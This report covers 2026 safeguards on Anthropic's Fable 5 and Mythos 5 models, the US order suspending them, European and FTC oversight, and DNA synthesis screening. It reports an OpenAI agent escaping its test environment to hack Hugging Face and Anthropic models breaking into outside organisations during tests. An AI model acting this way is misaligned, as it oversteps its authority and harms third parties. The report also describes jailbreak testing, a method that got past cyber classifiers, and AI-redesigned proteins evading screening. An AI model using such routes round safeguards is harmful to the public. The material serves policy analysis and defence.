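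Anthropic keeps records of all traffic, including traffic from business customers and from people who reach the model through another company's cloud service. It does this partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and staff can also use the records to find harmless requests that set off a classifier by mistake. Anthropic promised not to train models on the records, to log every time a person looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. Some customers still objected, and Anthropic changed the policy in September.

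### Separate permissions for cyber and biology

Mythos 5 still runs with some classifiers. Glasswing's members got the model with only the cyber classifiers lifted. Anthropic planned a second programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers lifted and the cyber ones still running. In the launch announcement, Anthropic calls this second version Mythos 5 in one place and Fable 5 without its biology safeguards in another, so a user's permissions are a better guide than the model's name to what they can do with it.

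There are good reasons to grant permissions for cybersecurity and biology separately. A record of defending computer networks is evidence that someone should have help with hacking tools, but not that they should have help with virology. People qualified to judge a security team's application are also unlikely to be qualified to judge a vaccine laboratory's. Separate permissions also limit the extra help to one field if a thief takes over an approved account or an employee misuses one. OpenAI made a similar choice when it kept its usual limits on hacking in GPT-Rosalind.

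The biology programme took longer to start. Anthropic already had a list of vetted security partners in June, and it moved them to the new model on launch day. It expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company had enrolled the first participants by late August, while other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models.

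### False alarms and misses

A classifier can make a mistake by flagging a harmless request (a false alarm) or by letting a dangerous one through (a miss). Setting it to flag more requests reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Suppose Fable 5 receives 100,000 harmless biology requests and 100 dangerous ones in one month. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Invented example | Harmless requests flagged | Dangerous requests missed |
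|---|---|---|
| Broad setting | 90,000 | 1 |
| Same classifier, narrower setting | 10,000 | 5 |
| Better classifier | 10,000 | 1 |

Under the broad setting, only about one flagged request in 900 is dangerous, so nearly everyone the classifier affects has done nothing wrong. The narrower setting flags 80,000 fewer harmless requests but misses four more dangerous ones, which means it avoids 20,000 false alarms for each extra miss. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm usually gives the user a somewhat worse answer. Most misses would also do little damage, since the user would still have to succeed in a laboratory, but one could contribute to a catastrophe.

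Anthropic chose the broad setting in June for this reason. The better classifier in the last row avoids the trade-off, but building one takes time. Developers have to specify in detail which requests are harmless, collect examples, retrain the classifier and check that people can't easily get past it.

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This made the false alarms look rare because the average included the many people who never asked about biology or security. A biologist could still have seen fallbacks in almost every session, and Anthropic said at the time that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back.

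### Complaints and the August change

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a quick backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as a major advance for science, yet scientists in those fields could not use it for much of their work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

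Another complaint was about secrecy. For a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI, Anthropic had planned to make the model less helpful without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company dropped this plan within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction, and used the visible fallback instead. A hidden safeguard gives a hostile user less to learn from, but an honest user can't tell whether a bad answer came from the model's limits or a deliberate restriction. A researcher could build on such an answer without knowing that it had been made less helpful.

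Anthropic took two months to improve the biology classifier. On 7 August, it announced a new version that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained it. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help health professionals with clinical questions.

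Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If fallbacks dropped by 85% while these requests were still being rerouted, most of the requests the first classifier caught must have been everyday ones.

Anthropic seems to have both improved the classifier and narrowed its safety margin, the very likely harmless requests it flags as a precaution. The company checked that the new version still "generally" fired on harmful requests and dual-use research, but the announcement included no miss rate. Outsiders can therefore see how much more convenient the change made the model, but not how much it reduced protection, if at all.

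Anthropic says it still blocks professional research because beneficial and harmful work can look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, came from the study of snake venom. The company also pointed to a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active offensive programmes.

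*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about specialised biological tools. It argues that content filters are a poor fit for biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do, and that developers should check users instead. The proposal borrows from banks' anti-money-laundering rules and begins with research institutions vouching for their own scientists. The argument applies less strongly to Fable 5 because its classifier can read a conversation in ordinary language.

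### Attempts to get past the classifiers

Before the June release, Anthropic invited outsiders to test its classifiers by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get past the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Other outside groups found none that worked on long agent tasks, although the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. One outside partner reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests about cyberattacks and had the most robust cyber safeguards of any model it had tested.

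Anthropic concluded that its cyber safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. It aims to make a method of breaking them so slow and expensive to find that the company notices and stops it before anyone uses it widely. Keeping records for 30 days is part of that plan.

The institute's result probably deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours. Its brief test made progress, which suggests that a skilled team with more time might succeed, and such teams can work on a public model for as long as they want. These results all concern cyber, and the launch announcement gave no comparable results for the biology classifier. A single success against that classifier could matter more and would be harder to notice.

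For version 5.1, Anthropic hired two outside organisations to test the cyber safeguards and the security company Gray Swan to run automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### Version 5.1 and its cyber rules

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the next version on 1 September, again as one model with two levels of access. The biology classifier had not changed since August. The main change for the public was in cyber, where users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

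Part of that reduction came from letting Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not write exploits for them. Requests to test a network by attacking it, or to search for flaws in finished programs whose source code isn't available, still went to an Opus model. This distinction is sensible because people who own a program usually have its source code and attackers often don't. But much software is open source, and knowing about a flaw helps an attacker as well as the person who repairs it.

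The rest came from greater accuracy. Fable 5.1's classifiers still fired more often than those on Opus 5, because the model was better at hacking and Anthropic wanted a wider margin of safety. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a business that routes requests between AI models, said that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A provider that blocks too much can lose customers to one that blocks less, and some of those customers may move to an open model with no working safeguards.

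Anthropic also offered business customers an alternative to the 30-day rule, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps their data in cloud storage they control. Automated monitoring still checks the data, but the customer's own staff do any human review unless the customer arranges otherwise. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

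The new system addresses a reasonable objection from banks and hospitals. It should work well when a thief has taken over an account, since the customer also wants to catch the thief. It looks weaker if a senior person at the company is misusing the model, or if the company itself is misusing it, because the reviewers then work for the people they are reviewing. Activity during the interim period would also leave no stored record to examine if a new kind of attack is discovered later.

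### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Version 5.1 gave biologists a defined route to the full model through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Vetted professionals get a version of Mythos with safeguards meant for research and development, while the cyber safeguards and all others stay in place. In June Anthropic had talked about removing the biology and chemistry safeguards for these users, but by September it described a more permissive set instead, so approved scientists still have some limits. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't run real-time blocking on GPT-Rosalind.

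Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the programme and enrol its first participants. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add more, both American and foreign. Laboratories outside the United States therefore had to wait, however strong their records. This restriction came after the US order that suspended both versions in June.

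Approved scientists benefited substantially from access to Mythos 5.1. In a new round of protein design, again with outside laboratory tests, nearly half of the model's designs attached to their targets, the highest rate Anthropic had measured. Mythos 5.1 also rewrote parts of seven openly available biology models, including Evo 2, making them run up to 2.5 times as fast with identical results. If a scientist had used Fable 5.1, molecular-design requests would have gone to Opus 5 instead.

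Version 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same two levels of access, and cost 20% less per token than version 5. By then Anthropic was inviting organisations doing beneficial biomedical work to apply to an expanded Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers the Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. Security teams apply separately to the Cyber Verification Program, the three-level programme that Glasswing's members joined in October. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, the cyber programme is open to people on any paid plan, and nobody needs it for everyday secure programming.

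The current terms for Mythos keep the 30-day retention rule by default. Anthropic lets eligible members of the cyber programme keep an existing zero-retention arrangement until the new storage system is ready, but mentions no such exception for life scientists. If the difference is deliberate, it makes sense, because a record of what a scientist asked may be the only early evidence of a harmful biological project.

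The Opus models have stayed close behind Mythos in protein design. On one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Opus therefore needs good biology safeguards too, which probably explains why the verification programme also covers Opus and Sonnet.

### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic measures its models against two thresholds, which correspond roughly to the two worries about novices and experts.

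A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to complete a project that would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

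Anthropic assumes that both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have reached CB-1, because the tests can't settle the question with confidence. It therefore applies the matching protections, including the older layer of classifiers and measures against theft of the weights.

Deciding whether Mythos 5 met the CB-2 threshold was harder. Anthropic concluded that it did not, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas, and could probably speed up an expert team working on a new weapon. It rated the resulting risk of catastrophe as low, though higher than for any previous model. In response, Anthropic put broad biology classifiers on Fable 5, restricting public access without waiting for a model to reach the threshold.

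Some of the strongest evidence came from harmless exercises. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI, gave each pair 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem, and had independent experts grade the results. If a general biologist with the model does as well as a specialist with it, specialist knowledge has become less scarce.

| Model | Problem | Result of the exercise | Finding on CB-2 |
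|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Protecting a crop from an imagined engineered disease | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Not reached, but close |
| Mythos 5.1, September | The same | Specialists slightly ahead; graders could not reliably tell the groups apart | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Separate scenarios on phages and rare-earth elements | Highest-rated report came from a team of phage experts; no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Not reached |

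In June the graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to write without AI. That is a large saving of time, but nobody tested whether the plans would work.

The other evidence, however, pointed to the models' limits. In June, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the models found them excellent at reading and combining published research, but poor at coming up with original ideas and judging which ideas were worth pursuing. The models tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them only when someone pointed out a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The main reason for the finding is that a specialist's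 judgement was still needed.

According to the system cards, Anthropic also treats Opus 5, the model that takes over flagged biology requests, as having reached CB-1. The fallback therefore does little to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and protection against them depends on the older layer of classifiers. The fallback mainly withholds the more advanced help that an expert could use.

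The second is theft. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It had no indication that states were prioritizing this. A stolen copy would have none of the classifiers, and Anthropic could not switch it off. Against the best-equipped attackers, a hosted model's safety therefore depends as much on the company's computer security as on its rules for users.

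### Outside views of the CB-2 decisions

An outside review of the public evidence on version 5.1 agreed that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but raised concerns about how Anthropic had decided this. The finding depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of those three rated its help as highly as Mythos 5's, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero out of four.

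The crop exercises support this criticism. Generalists beat specialists with Mythos 5, then fell slightly behind them with the more capable Mythos 5.1. The most likely explanation is that, with only five or six teams, a couple of strong or weak participants can change the outcome. A finding from such exercises could be right, but different volunteers could have produced the opposite result.

The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests, in which models and people analyse and design RNA sequences. They estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model, whose allowance of a million tokens cost at most $50. A larger budget might have improved the model's score. When Anthropic ran a version of the test that gave Mythos 5 more time, more tokens and reports of earlier attempts, most scores improved, though the reports may account for some of the improvement.

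The reviewers' most serious objection was that no independent group had checked the conclusion. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as its ability to automate AI research, but disclosed no similar assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise, Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data, and SecureBio had helped to build several of the tests, but this work was not an independent judgement of whether the model had reached the threshold. The reviewers wanted someone outside the company to see all the evidence, including the parts too sensitive to publish, and report a conclusion. This seems feasible, since SecureBio had already reviewed one of Anthropic's wider risk reports in this way.

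Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also agreed with the latest decision while doubting the method. Anthropic collects many scores, sees that they have risen a little and judges whether they are high enough overall, without having said what result would meet the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this has mostly led to good decisions so far, but is not convinced that it would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. Some judgement is unavoidable, because no single score can stand for a specialist's expertise. Anthropic could still say in advance which combination of results would change its decision, so that outsiders could check whether it kept to its own standard.

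## The US order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order from the US Commerce Department led the company to switch both off for all customers worldwide. The order relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. It was the first known use of that law against a particular AI model.

### From the order to the reversal

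Anthropic received the order on Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access to both models within hours. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

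The government was worried about a weakness in Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a way past some of these safeguards, and officials had learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the researchers' method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

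Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Gizmodo notes that Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity.

Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

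If those tests are right, the method gave an attacker almost no extra help, because other available models could do the same work. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials could reasonably worry that a safeguard which had failed on a minor request might fail on a serious one, especially since the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a much broader method before the release. However, that worry also applied to other companies' models, which the order did not cover.

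The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. This permission covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of partners at any time. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

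Access to Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations. Exporting the model no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still working with the government on when Project Glasswing's foreign members could use it. The government therefore kept some influence over who used the model after its order ended.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

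That judgement makes it harder to see what the order achieved beyond closing one gap. Much of that gap soon reopened, because from September Fable 5.1's looser cyber rules let the public search source code for flaws.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, officials get early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
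- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

It isn't clear to what extent the government made these commitments a condition of reversing the order. Anthropic says some of them continue earlier work. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) could not establish what the company had to do to satisfy the government.

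The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score close to zero on the first measure.

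A shared scale would have given both sides something more specific to argue about in June. But the companies drafting it also sell or host AI models, and would benefit from a scale that rates most weaknesses as minor. An independent body would judge the scores better, at least in cases that might lead a government to act.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

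Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the consultation and public notice that such controls require. The second allows a licence requirement when military intelligence users in certain countries might get hold of an item. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives this fear some factual basis, but found no precedent for using this ground to restrict people from every country.

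The larger dispute is over whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the same office.

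Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control. The first is the model's weights, which are the easiest to treat as technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. The second is the model's answers, which could contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking software. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not specify any kind of answer.

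That leaves access to the running model, but the department's past advice weighs against treating such access as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

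The government could argue that access amounts to a transfer because users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct much of the code from the program. The comparison is good, though distillation may be easier to do at scale. The order also went much further than distillation would justify, because it blocked even a single question, while copying a model requires huge numbers of them.

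Lawyers disagree about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein thought it plausible on its face, but treating access as a release is "a considerable stretch", according to Harvard Law Review. No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

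A new BIS rule in November dealt with remote access to chips, so it did not settle the matter. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and some other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also removed AI model weights from the list of controlled items. The government had not enforced that entry since May 2025. If officials want to restrict another model, they will probably have to write another letter and rely on the same untested argument.

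The government may not need a letter to restrict a model. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, after the government asked it to limit the launch. When a company agrees to such a request, its customers have no order to challenge in court.

### Withdrawal in hours, for everyone

The order shows how quickly a hosted model can be withdrawn. Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, became unavailable the same evening. Nobody could withdraw Evo 2 or GLM-5.3 this way, because their weights are public. Tech Policy Press notes that earlier American controls on weights did not cover open-weight models because nobody can contain a model once its developer has published it. US officials could perhaps stop an American developer from publishing a model, but they could not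 stop a Chinese developer.

Switching off a model also can't take back answers that people already have, and in this case attackers could still use other models to do everything the Amazon researchers had reportedly achieved. The order made more difference to anyone who might have found a broader method, because they could no longer use Fable 5 to reach Mythos 5's most dangerous abilities while Anthropic worked on the safeguards. It changed little for the public in biology, because Fable 5 was already sending most biology questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed online.

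The suspension harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Security teams lost the strongest tool they had for finding flaws in their own systems. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some companies might not know they depended on the model, because their software switched to Anthropic's latest model automatically or used it through another supplier.

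Much of this disruption occurred because the order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Two weeks later the government could restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations because their identities were already known. Trusted access therefore makes it possible for a provider to cut off one institution or country without affecting the rest. Extending this to the general public would mean checking the identity of everyone who uses a chatbot, which is a large loss of privacy for the sake of a rare emergency.

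Frequent shutdowns could also push customers towards models that no government can switch off. A company that lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks has a new reason to keep an open model on its own computers. If customers switched, the government would have more control over one model but would no longer be able to monitor some of its former users.

Some observers thought the motive was political. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, which had declared it a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others replied that Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was dangerous and should not be surprised that a government believed it. Public information doesn't establish the motive, but the doubt is itself harmful. Users are more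 likely to accept a shutdown if they know the rules in advance. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and set out in law.

### European and American regulators

The European Union has a law of this kind, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has older powers that it can apply to AI companies. The table compares the EU law and the FTC's powers with export controls. The entries on biological tools are partly inference, because officials have said little about them.

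| Power | What officials can require | Open general models | Specialised biological tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A licence before a foreigner receives a named item | Mostly out of reach once public | Mostly out of reach once public |
| EU AI Act | Information, access for testing, safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines | Covered, though nobody can retrieve the copies | Probably not covered |
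| FTC consumer protection powers | Documents and testimony; an end to unfair or deceptive practices | Only through a company's claims and conduct | Rarely covered |

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with informal talks with companies and reserves its formal powers for cases that talks don't resolve.

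The strictest duties apply to the most advanced general models, whose developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes biological incidents and cyberattacks among these risks. Article 53 of the Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless their model is in this group. The Commission could therefore demand tests of a leading open model, or order its developer to stop offering it in Europe.

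These rules cover models that can perform many different tasks, so they probably exclude biological tools such as Evo 2, which only reads and writes DNA. The rules would still apply to a general model that operates such a tool as an agent.

The first test of these powers concerns accidents in company laboratories. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

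In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The European process is far slower than the American letter, but the companies know which duties they may have broken and have had a chance to answer before any penalty.

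The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, Europe would have the least power over unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable.

The FTC's inquiry concerns consumer protection. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In a separate 2025 inquiry into chatbots, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they reduced harm, enforced their own rules and used personal information from conversations. Such demands can reveal whether a company's safeguards work as advertised, which outsiders have found difficult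 to check.

The agency has no general power to license AI models or decide who may use them. It can act against companies that mislead their customers or treat them unfairly, which could include a company that made false claims about an open model's safety. It would have little basis to act against a company that described a dangerous model accurately. It also has limited authority over non-profit organisations, such as the Arc Institute and many of the universities that develop biological tools.

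## Controls on DNA orders and pathogen data

None of these legal powers can retrieve a copy of Evo 2 from someone's computer. Controls on DNA orders and pathogen data can still apply to people whatever model they have and however they got it, because turning a model's output into something physical requires DNA, and training a model on dangerous viruses requires data about them.

### What a DNA maker checks

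Most laboratories buy their DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it back. Some instead own a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site.

DNA synthesis screening covers both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", the company checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a legitimate use for the DNA before shipping it. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US government's health preparedness office, extends the customer check to everyone who receives such DNA and recommends that they all keep records. It also recommends that makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers check their customers, and that the machines identify sequences of concern before making them.

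The customer check resembles OpenAI's vetting for GPT-Rosalind but is narrower, because a DNA maker can ask why a customer wants a particular piece of DNA, whereas OpenAI has to judge a whole research programme in advance.

DNA makers began screening orders though no law required it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made a virus from chemically produced DNA and showed how others might misuse the technology. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2010, the US government published its first guidance, which was voluntary.

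### A weakness in screening software

Comparing an order with known sequences works best when the dangerous sequence resembles a known one. Two proteins with quite different sequences can sometimes have the same function, and AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed some harmful proteins after AI had redesigned them. The team told the software's suppliers before publishing, and the suppliers improved their products, which then caught many more of the redesigned proteins but still missed some.

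The researchers made none of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful. It does show that screening software needs regular testing against new design tools. The suppliers responded faster than many of the open-source projects that received reports from Project Glasswing, probably because there were only a few suppliers and they had paid staff to do the work.

The team also had to decide how much to publish. Other scientists needed the details to check the findings and build better software, but the same details could help someone evade screening. They published their conclusions and general approach in the journal and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Scientists can apply to IBBIS for access, and it checks who they are and why they want the material.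 Requests for the more hazardous parts require closer review.

This tiered access works much like trusted access to a model, except that IBBIS can't take back a file it has shared, whereas a provider can cut off access to a hosted model. It also makes the study harder to check, since most readers have to trust the few people who have seen everything. The reviews cost money, and a scientist whom IBBIS turned down might reasonably want to appeal. Even so, it was a sensible compromise here, because the people who most needed the details were a small, identifiable group of screening specialists, and keeping everything secret would have left them with less to work from.

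Wittmann and Horvitz have since worked with staff from several screening companies and DNA makers on *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which examines how well software that compares sequences can handle AI-assisted design. CSIS, a Washington policy institute, makes a related criticism of the official lists of dangerous agents in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. The main US list has 63 entries, and a list can't include an organism that nobody has made yet. CSIS adds that designing such an organism is considerably beyond today's AI systems.

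One proposed improvement is to screen sequences for what they would do as well as what they look like. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because a protein must obey physical and chemical constraints to work, and a model can learn those constraints. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, before moving on to more complex functions. However, if *Know Your Scientist* is right that it is hard to predict what a new sequence will do, function-based screening will make many mistakes at first, and staff will have to sort out the false alarms.

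### The law in the United States

The United States has no law that makes every DNA maker screen its orders, but the government attaches conditions to its research money. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House issued rules in April 2024 requiring laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that met its screening standards. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules, but they missed that deadline by 15 months.

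The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

- Laboratories with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
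- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- NIST sets the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests suppliers with simulated attacks.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against their whole university. NTI considers the testing and penalties a clear improvement on the 2024 rules, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves.

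The policy doesn't bind buyers without federal money, though the May 2025 order had aimed to extend screening to them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. That figure measures research rather than DNA orders, and many suppliers screen all their customers anyway, so the share of orders that nobody checks may be much smaller. A later administration could also weaken the policy without congressional approval, and NIST can carry out its role only if it has the budget.

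A law could fix most of this. An open letter to Congress in June 2026 called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. NSCEB (2026), the national commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. Quartz (2026) reports that they included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter.

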